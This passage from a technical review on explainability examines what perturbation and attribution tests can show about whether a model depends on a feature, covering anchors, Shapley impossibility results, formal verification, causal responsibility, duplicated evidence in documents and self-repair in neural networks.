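When the output is either 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the output changes. Keeping only x1 leaves a ¼ probability of a change, so the distortion is ½ × ¼ = ⅛. At (1, 1, 1), the smallest set that can be kept with no distortion is x1 and x2. Keeping x3 alone is worse than keeping nothing, because x3 = 1 makes the original output less likely.

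At (1, 1, 0), x3 alone guarantees the output, and so do x1 and x2 together. The method returns x3 because it is the smaller set, and labels x1 and x2 "non-relevant". As with the two dogs, a feature's absence from the smallest set shows only that another set was enough.

The smallest set also depends on the tolerance. If an investigator accepts any set that preserves the output with a probability of at least 0.6, the smallest set is empty for both inputs, because random values give 1 five times out of eight. An empty explanation would then reflect how often the function returns 1 on random values.

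### Why the smallest set is hard to find

With three features, one can check all eight sets. Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons why this is impractical for larger inputs. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, and checking one set exactly can mean trying every combination of values for the remaining features. With 100 features, of which 10 stay fixed, that is 2^90 combinations. They prove that the combined problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which researchers assume is considerably harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

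Sampling mostly solves the second difficulty. A few thousand random draws give a good enough estimate of how often the output stays the same to tell whether a set meets the required rate, unless the true rate is extremely close to it. But searching through the sets remains hard, even if a set larger than necessary is acceptable. Keeping all d features always works, and the result is at most d times the size of the smallest set that works. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result for every function. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

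The proof builds a logic puzzle into a classifier, which returns 1 if its input solves the puzzle or if every switch in a very long row is on. In the input to be explained, all the switches are on. If the puzzle has a solution, keeping a small set of features that encodes it is enough to make the output almost certain. Otherwise, the smallest sufficient set includes nearly the entire row of switches. Even a rough estimate of the size of the smallest set would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution, which no known algorithm can determine efficiently for all puzzles.

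This is a worst-case result, and the classifiers people train may be easier. For decision trees, *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem falls from NP^PP to NP. For neural networks, though, a fast method is generally not guaranteed to find the smallest set. An investigator can check by sampling that a set is sufficient, but some of its features may still be unnecessary.

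Macdonald and colleagues use an approximation that resembles the bottleneck. They give every pixel a score s between 0 and 1, mix the pixel with noise in that proportion, and minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the scores. For a handwritten six, the highest scores were near the top of the digit, where a six differs from a zero or an eight. They then started from random images and restored the original pixels in order of their scores. On handwritten digits, the distortion fell faster than with the other methods they tested, but on colour photographs it fell faster only while few pixels had been restored. They chose the penalty using a single image from each dataset. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) later replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the sum of the scores, giving direct control over the explanation's size.

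### Anchors

Anchors express a sufficient set of features as a rule that people can apply to new cases. In an early version, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, look for the shortest rule that almost always preserves the model's answer, which is nearly the same problem as finding the smallest low-distortion set. The full method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) present in *Anchors*, instead looks for the rule that applies most widely:

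maximise coverage(A), subject to precision(A) ≥ τ

Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying rule A for which the model gives its original answer. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The experiments set the precision threshold τ to 0.95. Because the method estimates precision by sampling, it guarantees only with high probability that a rule meets the threshold.

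For the review "This movie is not bad", the rule is that "not" and "bad" are both present. When the method replaces the other words with similar ones that have the same part of speech, the model still almost always predicts a positive review. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It uses most of its samples on candidates whose precision is hard to tell apart.

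For the small function at (1, 1, 0), the rules "x3 = 0" and "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" both have perfect precision. The first covers half of all inputs and the second a quarter, so the method returns the first. Like the rate-distortion method, it gives only one of the two sufficient explanations. Anchors can use ranges, such as a credit score of at most 649, whereas a rate-distortion set fixes exact values.

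Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 26 students could predict a model's answers after seeing one explanation. On income predictions, those who had seen an anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68% for LIME. But they answered only 43% of the cases, compared with 89% for LIME, because they could tell when the anchor's rule didn't apply. On predictions of reoffending, accuracy was 98% with either explanation.

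Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the boundary between two answers. For a man whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the rule needed nine conditions. The search can also return different rules for the same unaltered record. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) reports an average of seven per record in a dataset on reoffending. Rules for different records can contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely, but *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their set-up on three datasets and found conflicting anchors in all three.

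A precision of 95% also allows exceptions, and the rule doesn't identify them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that anchors with less than perfect precision are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can follow the rule almost everywhere and still depart from it on any particular input. Anchors become informative if their precision is perfect or if the tree's depth has a known limit. An auditor who doesn't know whether either condition holds can use an anchor to predict what the model will usually do, but not to rule out that a feature missing from the rule decides a particular case.

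## What an unchanged output shows

When an investigator removes a feature and the output stays the same, it is tempting to conclude that the model does not depend on that feature. The conclusion needs four premises:

- the edit really removed the information in the feature;
- nothing else could stand in for it;
- the measure was fine enough to register an effect;
- the investigator tried enough replacements and contexts.

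Even if none of them holds, the test shows that the measured output is the same for these two inputs. The table gives the strongest conclusion available at each step. Each row assumes that the premises above it hold.

| Premise | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real removal | The model can produce this output without the information in the feature | The output survives this particular edit |
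| No substitute | The feature made no measurable difference to this output | Everything else was sufficient, and the model may still depend on the feature |
| Fine measure | Any effect on this output is below a known size | A large effect may have stopped just short of changing the answer |
| Enough replacements and contexts | Dependence is rare or absent in the range tested | The conclusion covers only this input and this replacement |

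Even with all four premises in place, the model only probably lacks the dependence, unless the test covers every possible case.

### How strong the evidence is

An unchanged output is evidence against dependence whenever it is more likely without dependence than with it. Bayes's rule gives the strength of that evidence:

P(dependence | no change) = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × 0.95)

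The prior is the probability of dependence before the test, and the miss rate is the share of cases with real dependence that the test fails to detect. The 0.95 means that when there is no dependence, the output stays the same in 95% of cases and changes for other reasons in the rest.

If the prior probability of dependence is 0.5 and the test misses 15% of real dependence, an unchanged output lowers that probability to 0.075 / 0.55, or about 0.14, assuming a 5% false-positive rate. This is a good reason to doubt that the model depends on the feature. If the test misses 85%, the probability falls only to about 0.47, so the investigator has learned almost nothing. An auditor who starts at 0.9, perhaps because earlier versions of the model relied on the feature, is still at about 0.59 after an unchanged output on the test that misses 15%.

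Repetition helps if the tests miss independently. Two unchanged outputs from the better test lower the probability of dependence from 0.5 to about 0.02, while the weaker test needs 27 to lower it below 0.05. But tests often miss a dependence for the same reason. Deleting sentence A from the bridge passage, for example, misses the dependence every time.

A null result therefore means little without an estimate of the miss rate. Researchers can estimate it by running the same test on models known to depend on a feature, such as a classifier trained to respond to a watermark. The estimate may be too low if the model under study has more ways to compensate than those models do.

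### Trials and equivalence

Testing a removal on many inputs can put an upper bound on how often it changes the output. Suppose an investigator draws 100 inputs at random, removes the feature from each and sees no change. If the removal changed the output on a fraction p of all such inputs, the probability of seeing no change would be (1 − p)^100. That equals 5% when p is 0.0295, so the investigator can be 95% confident that the rate of change is below about 3%. For n trials with no change, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials.

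The bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs and replacements. In a collection where 99 out of 100 passages give the bridge's date twice, deleting one mention of the date changes the answer in about 1% of cases, so there is a 37% chance of seeing no change in any of 100 trials. If every passage gave the date only once, the same deletion would change nearly every answer.

When the output is a number, it almost always changes somewhat, and investigators often report that the change was "not significant". This does not show that the effect is negligible, since a small or noisy sample can also produce a non-significant result. In an equivalence test, the investigator first states the smallest effect that would matter, then concludes that the outputs are equivalent only if the data rule out an effect that large in either direction. The usual version, at the 5% level, requires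 the 90% confidence interval for the effect to lie entirely between minus and plus the stated value.

For example, if removing a feature lowers the probability of the answer by 0.004 on average, with a standard error of 0.01, the 90% interval runs from about −0.012 to 0.020. This shows equivalence if the smallest effect that matters is 0.05, but not if it is 0.01. With a standard error of 0.1, the interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.17 and would not show equivalence at either threshold. The result of an ordinary significance test would be "not significant" in all these cases.

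Opposite effects can also cancel when averaged over inputs, as they do in the Shapley values for XOR. Comparing the average absolute change with the noise floor would reveal these effects.

### When the label hides the effect

Many tests record only whether the model's answer changed. For a yes-or-no question, the answer depends on the sign of the margin m, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The probability of "yes" is:

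p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

If removing a feature cuts the margin from 4 to 0.5, the probability of "yes" falls from 98% to 62%. The answer is still "yes", so a test that compares only answers shows no effect, although the margin has fallen by seven-eighths. Removing one feature at a time can leave the answer unchanged even when two features each contribute more than half of the margin. If each contributes 2.5 to a margin of 4, removing either one leaves 1.5 and the answer is still "yes", but removing both leaves −1 and the answer becomes "no".

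Probabilities can hide an effect too, when the model is very confident. A fall in the margin from 12 to 8 lowers the probability of "yes" by only 0.0003, whereas an equal fall from 4 to 0 lowers it from 0.98 to 0.50. The margin is therefore the better measure for detecting dependence, though the label is the right one for an applicant who only wants to know whether the bank would have decided differently.

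### The impossibility theorems

People also draw the inference from importance scores, without looking at the outputs behind them. Researchers analyzing cancer trials, for instance, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* to show what is wrong with the practice.

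Their theorems cover scoring methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values as computed by SHAP have both properties.

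The problem appears even in a model f with a single feature z. Suppose z is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the input to explain is z = 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be f(0) minus the average of f.

| Model | Output as z rises from 0 | Average output | Score at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0 | Stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| f = z | Rises | 0 | 0 |
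| f = −z | Falls | 0 | 0 |
| f = z up to 0.5, then nine times as steep | Rises | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first three models behave differently around the input but all score zero. The second and fourth models are identical for every z up to 0.5, but their scores differ. The fourth model's score is negative even though raising z raises its output. The score compares the output with an average over the whole range, so it depends on what the model does far from the input.

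Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a class of models is flexible enough, then for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. The proof fixes the behaviour near the input and changes the function elsewhere until the average takes the required value. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

It follows that nobody can reliably tell from such a score whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Let sensitivity be the probability of correctly recognising a model that responds to the feature, and specificity the probability of correctly recognising one that does not, each for the least favourable model. Then, for any way of reading the score:

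sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A person who ignores the score and tosses a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that half of all scores are misleading, and knowing how developers trained a model might rule out the functions that produce the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages. One simple family they consider is f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

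They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at identifying the features with the largest effects and at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images every method was close to chance, but the features were single pixels, so this is weak evidence about larger patches.

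The theorem does not apply to leave-one-out scores, because they are not complete. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate it when they cite it as a limit on every attribution method. *VARSHAP* (2025) treats reliance on the model's behaviour far from the input as a fault of SHAP in particular and proposes a score based on variance near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model directly. This comes with a guarantee if the output can never change by more than L times the change in the feature. An effect of size ε must then extend over a stretch of feature values at least ε/L wide. A random draw from a range of width δ lands on that stretch with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ), so the probability that n draws all miss it is at most:

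(1 − ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, twenty draws have about a 1% chance of missing the effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. The investigator also needs to know L, which is rarely available for a large network.

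### A score of zero on every record

Averaging scores over a dataset does not solve the problem. Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over all their records and discard the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can score exactly zero on every record even though the output depends on it.

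A small table can reproduce the effect. Suppose a dataset contains three kinds of record in equal numbers: (x1, x2) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The model's outputs are:

| x1 | Output if x2 = 0 | Output if x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing x1 from 0 to 1 in the first kind of record moves the output from 1 to −1, and both records occur in the data, so the model depends on x1. But SHAP's marginal sampling combines values from different records. For (0, 0), restoring x1 first lowers the average output from 0 to ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−5) = −1, and restoring it second raises the average from 0 to 1. The Shapley value of x1 is the mean of these two effects, which is zero. The same cancellation happens at (1, 0), and at (2, 1) both effects are zero. The averages include the outputs −5 and 5, which no real record produces, and these hide the dependence on x1.

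Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's Shapley value is zero for every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations absent from the data, the function does not depend on that feature anywhere in that range. In the example, the score at (0, 1) is −3, which reveals the dependence. They advise shuffling every column independently before computing and averaging the scores. They show that a low average then justifies discarding the feature, even with the approximation that the SHAP software uses. As with the total Sobol index, the conclusion requires features that vary independently.

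### Logical relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, decide whether a feature matters without using averages. They start from sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is irreducible if dropping any member breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise.

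This definition handles redundancy well: both sentences that date the bridge are relevant, although neither is necessary.

Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some irreducible set of features that can be changed to alter the output. The model therefore depends on every relevant feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva use a function of three bits that works like a switch:

f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR ((NOT x1) AND x3)

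The output equals x2 when x1 is 1 and x3 when x1 is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. The irreducible sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, so all three features are relevant. Changing x1 alone has no effect, but changing x1 and x3 together changes the output to 0.

The Shapley value of x1 is nevertheless zero. Here the removed bits are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x1 can return at any point in the six possible orders:

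| Features already restored | Average output without x1 | Average output with x1 | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| x2 | ¾ | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | ¾ | ½ | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The switch, x1, scores zero because its gain of ¼ when added after x2 cancels its loss of ¼ when added after x3. x2 scores ⅜ and x3 scores ⅛. A program that reads the switch first would read x1 and then x2 on this input, and never x3. The Shapley values therefore give credit to the one bit this program ignored and none to the switch. Relevance does not track use either, since it counts all three bits.

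The opposite mismatch occurs at (1, 0, 1), where the output is 0. The only irreducible set is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is ⅛.

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four bits for such cases. In 7,800 of them (11.9%), a relevant feature scored zero on at least one input. In 61.7%, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that functions with these mismatches exist for any number of features above two or three.

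Neither result shows how often trained models behave this way. Counting functions gives every possible truth table the same weight, and few of those tables represent a model that a developer would train. Huang and Marques-Silva also tested classifiers learned from six public datasets. They found no relevant feature with a Shapley value of zero, but for three of the datasets, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones on more than half of the inputs.

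### Do Shapley values answer another question?

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that a feature's share of the credit was never meant to show whether the feature belongs to a rule. This reply comes mainly from general accounts of attribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) separates methods that divide a prediction into contributions from those that look for sufficient sets, but acknowledges that Shapley values can mislead. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each addresses a question set by its own assumptions.

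The case of x3 at (1, 0, 1) supports the reply. Someone who learns only that x3 is 1 should raise the expected output from ½ to ¾, and the Shapley value includes this fact about the function. The critics are also right that no irreducible rule for this prediction includes x3. But the function depends on x3 when x1 is 0, so "irrelevant" applies only to this prediction, not to the model as a whole.

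One of Shapley's axioms gives zero to a player who never affects a game's outcome. This does not guarantee, as people often assume, that a feature without influence scores zero. The outcomes in this game are average outputs for sets of features, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that a variable the function ignores may still affect those averages, as the near-copy does under conditional sampling.

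The reply correctly explains what Shapley values measure. Even on this account, a feature can score zero and still be able to alter the prediction, which is the point that matters for an unchanged output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still warn that the usual scores can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions.

The critics would keep Shapley values but define the underlying game differently, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues. One such definition gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not. Restoring a feature can never destroy a guarantee, so effects cannot cancel, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For the switch at (1, 1, 1), x2 scores ⅔, and x1 and x3 score ⅙ each.

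Such scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier. A score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would show whether the feature is relevant, so no efficient algorithm can compute such a score for all of those classifiers unless P = NP.

### What verification can prove

Sampling can reveal a case in which a feature matters, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. If a model returns the AND of 30 bits, an investigator who flips the first bit under a million random settings of the other 29 has a 99.8% chance of seeing no change in the output.

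Formal verification treats the model as a mathematical object and reasons about all inputs at once. To check for dependence on x1, a solver searches for two inputs that differ only in x1 and give different outputs. If it finds a pair, the pair itself is the evidence. If it proves that no pair exists, the model does not depend on x1. To check whether a set S guarantees the output for an input v, the solver tests this statement:

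for every input x: if x agrees with v on all features in S, then f(x) = f(v)

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a decision tree with four binary features that returns 0 for the input (0, 0, 0, 0). One can find an irreducible set by starting with all four features fixed and trying to release them one at a time. x1 can be released because (1, 0, 0, 0) also gives 0, but releasing x2, x3 or x4 as well would allow some input that gives 1. Fixing {x2, x3, x4} at 0 therefore guarantees the output, and the search needed only one check per feature.

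The proof shows only that x1 makes no difference while the other three features are 0. The tree's output can depend on x1 when x4 is 1, since the input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives 1 and (1, 0, 0, 1) gives 0.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reports that the feature sets returned by sampling-based tools such as Anchors usually fail this kind of check. These failures count less against Anchors than they might seem to, because it guarantees only that a rule holds for most of the altered inputs. A single exception is enough to fail a check over all inputs, even one that could never occur in practice, such as a pregnant man. The solver can exclude impossible inputs only if someone specifies them.

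Verification also requires the model's exact structure and weights, which outsiders do not have for a commercial system. According to Marques-Silva, the best-known limitation of the approach is that it scales poorly to complex models. Proof is a realistic alternative to sampling for decision trees and other small classifiers, but an auditor of a large hosted model has to rely on trials and report the resulting bound.

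Proving that a model's output is independent of a feature does not show that the model never uses the feature. For example, a program that computes x2 + x1 − x1 reads x1 on every run, although x1 can never change its output.

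## Redundancy and compensation

Perturbation tests can miss what a model relies on when a document repeats a fact or when one part of a network can replace another. The same problem arises in what philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and one match is enough to burn it down. Taking away one match at a time suggests that neither caused the fire, because the forest would still have burned.

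### Changing something else first

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing a possible cause after changing other things. Without the second match, the forest still burns, but the fire now depends on the first match, so the first match counts as a cause.

Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, simplify this definition for features that do not influence one another. A feature p is a cause of the output if there is a set W of other features for which two things hold:

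- masking W, or any part of it, leaves the output the same;
- masking W and p together changes the output.

The first condition prevents p from getting credit for a change that W produces without it. If k is the number of features in the smallest such set, then:

degree of responsibility of p = 1 / (k + 1)

A feature with no such set has a responsibility of 0.

If only one sentence in the bridge passage gives the year, deleting it changes the answer. W can then be empty, so k is 0 and the sentence's responsibility is 1. If sentences A and B both give the year, deleting A changes the answer only if B has already been deleted. The smallest W for A is therefore {B}, and A's responsibility is ½. If a third sentence, C, also gives the year, B and C must both be deleted first, so W is {B, C} and A's responsibility is ⅓.

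Responsibility, unlike the Shapley value, distinguishes redundant sentences (OR) from sentences that are all needed together (AND). If any one of n copies is enough for the answer, each has a responsibility of 1/n. If the answer needs all n sentences, each has a responsibility of 1. The Shapley value of each sentence is 1/n in both cases.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses a later definition of cause, which lets an investigator hold other things at their actual values but not change them. If either match alone would have burned the forest, the cause of the fire is now the two matches together, and each match is only part of the cause. If the forest needs two matches to burn and exactly two fall, each match is a cause by itself. For a perturbation test with independent features, this means looking for a group of features with no unnecessary members whose removal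 changes the output.

Neither definition shows which sentence a program read unless the causal model includes the program's intermediate steps. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) represent a classifier by its input pixels and a single output, with no intermediate steps. In such a model, a program that reads the bridge passage from the top is identical to one that reads it from the bottom.

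### Responsibility in photographs

Calculating the responsibility of every pixel exactly would take too long. The 2021 method divides a photograph into four regions, masks them in every combination and calculates each region's responsibility. It then divides the regions that matter into smaller ones and repeats the process. Because the result depends on how the photograph is first divided, the method averages over many random divisions. If two regions each show enough of a dog for the model to recognize it, both get a responsibility of ½, whereas leave-one-out would give both zero.

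The 2026 version, a program called ReX, looks for sets of pixels that are enough to preserve the classification and have no unnecessary members. It defines a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it. Two features that are each enough on their own now get 1, and two that are needed together get ½, which reverses the earlier values. Anyone reading a responsibility map therefore needs to know which definition it uses.

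In one test photograph, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus. After a few dozen random divisions of the image, the map had a peak on either side of the person. After 100, the rear tyre dominated, but the other peak remained. The rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to output "bus", and so was the front tyre with a very small piece of the rear one. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, since each division into four regions has only 16 combinations. The method can miss an important pixel if everything around it is unimportant, although Chockler and colleagues did not encounter this in practice.

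### Facts that appear more than once

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao et al., 2026) measured how often long documents repeat the facts that questions ask about. One question is about the peak percentage of voters who thought a campaign had more mudslinging than earlier ones. The benchmark's annotators had marked a chart on page 7 as the source of the answer, 92%, but the same number also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

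Claude, a language model, annotated the copies following written instructions. It listed the facts needed for each answer, searched the whole document and marked every region that established a fact by itself. A strict copy had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" counted only as a loose copy of 33%. Two people then re-annotated 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. They confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had reported them, and both found copies in 4 of the 30 where it had reported none.

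On a benchmark of long PDF documents, 19.5% of the 154 test questions had a strict copy outside the marked source. Correcting for missed copies raises the figure to between 30% and 33%, but the correction is based on only 15 questions. Copies were most common in financial reports, where about half the questions had one.

In the masking experiment, the researchers gave four models six pages at a time and covered lines of text with grey boxes. They compared facts that were repeated on another of the six pages with facts whose key wording appeared only in the marked region. The table gives the survival rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

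| Model | Correct answers with a copy | Marked region masked | Every known instance masked | No copy, marked region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Masking the marked region left 25 of Qwen2.5-VL's 29 answers correct, and masking every instance left 9 correct. Masking the same area of random text changed at most about 10% of any model's answers, so the amount of masked text does not explain the difference. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen2.5-VL's 55-point difference runs from 37 to 75 points.

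The figures for GPT-6.1 Sol are harder to interpret because the masks often failed to remove the fact. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance that no more than 20% of a model's correct answers should stay correct after masking, counting only facts that had no copy and that the model could not give without the document. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 28.4% stayed correct. In 14 of these 19 cases the fact was still on the pages, for instance in a picture, and in the other five the model had apparently recalled the published source. InternVL3 also exceeded the limit, but only narrowly. Such answers stay correct under both kinds of masking, which reduces the measured difference.

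The researchers separate three questions that a masking test can raise:

- Region necessity: does the answer change when one region is masked?
- Fact dependence: does the answer change when every instance of the fact is masked?
- Source attribution: which instance did the model read?

When a fact appears in four places in a document, masking one of them, such as the chart on page 7, tests only whether the model needs that region. If the answer stays the same, the region is unnecessary, but the model may still need the document. Masking all four places tests whether the answer depends on the fact. No combination of masks shows which of the four the model read.

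The distinction matters for EVICT, a method for deciding when a vision-language model should decline to answer. EVICT masks the region that the model cites and asks the question again. If the answer stays the same, EVICT treats it as independent of the evidence and abstains. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked region, and an answer counted as unchanged if it stayed correct. EVICT would then withhold 86.2% of the model's correct answers when the fact had a copy, compared with 15.7% when it did not. The EVICT paper lists duplicated evidence as a known weakness. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, because only 18% of the readable regions that Qwen2.5-VL cited overlapped the relevant fact.

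Masking can also bias the choice of test questions. DocAttriBench, a benchmark for locating evidence, masks one page element at a time to identify the correct region and filters out ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies. Yuan and colleagues lacked the filtering records, so they could not confirm that the copies caused the difference.

### How scores divide the credit

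ContextCite's scores shrink when sentences repeat a fact. Yuan and colleagues measured this with 128 random subsets per answer. When a fact had a copy, the marked block of text scored about a third as much as marked blocks without copies, and its average rank was 13.0 instead of 2.7. All instances of a fact together scored about as much as a single block without copies.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose m sentences each give the answer, and a random subset keeps each sentence with a probability of ½. Removing one of them matters only if the subset has already left out the other m − 1, so its expected score, as a share of the full effect, is:

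1 / 2^(m − 1)

Each copy's score is ½ with two copies, ¼ with three and 1/16 with five. The five scores total only 5/16. The penalty that ContextCite uses to keep its list of sources short could then reduce them all to zero, and the response would appear to have no source even though the document states the fact five times.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026) argue that repetition should earn no credit, so they score each passage by the information it provides about the model's output once all the other passages are known. In their example, one person tells a traveller to turn left and a second repeats the advice. The researchers want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero, so the first person would get no credit either. Their claim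 that adding a redundant passage does not affect the other scores fails for the same reason. The method may prevent overcounting, but like leave-one-out, it can miss a passage's influence when another passage repeats it.

### What the model already knows

A language model may have learned the answer in training, in which case it has another copy of the fact that editing the text cannot remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues intend ContextCite to assign no source to a statement that comes from training. But low scores for every source do not prove that a statement came from training, because the model may have used the passage even though it could have answered without it.

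In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared passages' scores before and after training a model on some of the relevant material. With Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings of passages was only 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods they tested, where 1 means identical rankings. They consider this a fault because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score when the model also knows the fact. That is reasonable for a reader who wants evidence for the answer, but if the aim is to test whether the answer depends on the passage, the score should fall once the model can answer without it.

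Replacing a fact with a false one can reveal more than deleting it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They classed the original answer as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original one. Across six models, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify. An early version of the test left the original value in passage titles, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory.

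They then tested whether deletion could identify the same answers. They measured this by the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory above a randomly chosen one from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Removing a passage may barely change the output whether or not the model used it, because another passage or the model's memory can still supply the value.

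The best methods compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, and had an average AUC of 0.79. But they mainly detected whether the model could produce the value without the passages, which did not mean that it answered from memory when it had them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value unaided for 220 of the answers, yet in 191 of these cases it gave the false value after the edit.

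Replacement also does not fully show which source the model used. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers were classified as coming from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The model gave its original answers before the false dates were chosen, so the classification must partly reflect how plausible the altered passage was.

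### Self-repair

When an investigator ablates one component of a network, later components sometimes change in a way that preserves part of the output. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe earlier work on it in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported compensation between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalization, which rescales a network's activity, and part to a small number of neurons. They concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

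The best-documented case of compensation is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information between words, help produce the correct name. Removing all three lowers the margin between "Mary" and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, known as backups, compensate, and their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

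Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by removing the main heads first. They then compare two effects for each remaining head u, where S is the set of main heads:

score of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S intact

The size of an effect is the average squared change in the model's predictions, with more weight on likely words. A completely inactive backup head has no effect in the intact model, so ablating it cannot distinguish it from a useless head unless the main heads have already been removed.

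For GPT-2 small, this score distinguished the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ablating heads one at a time. The result was specific to the main heads, since the AUC fell to about 0.40 when Gong and colleagues instead used other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

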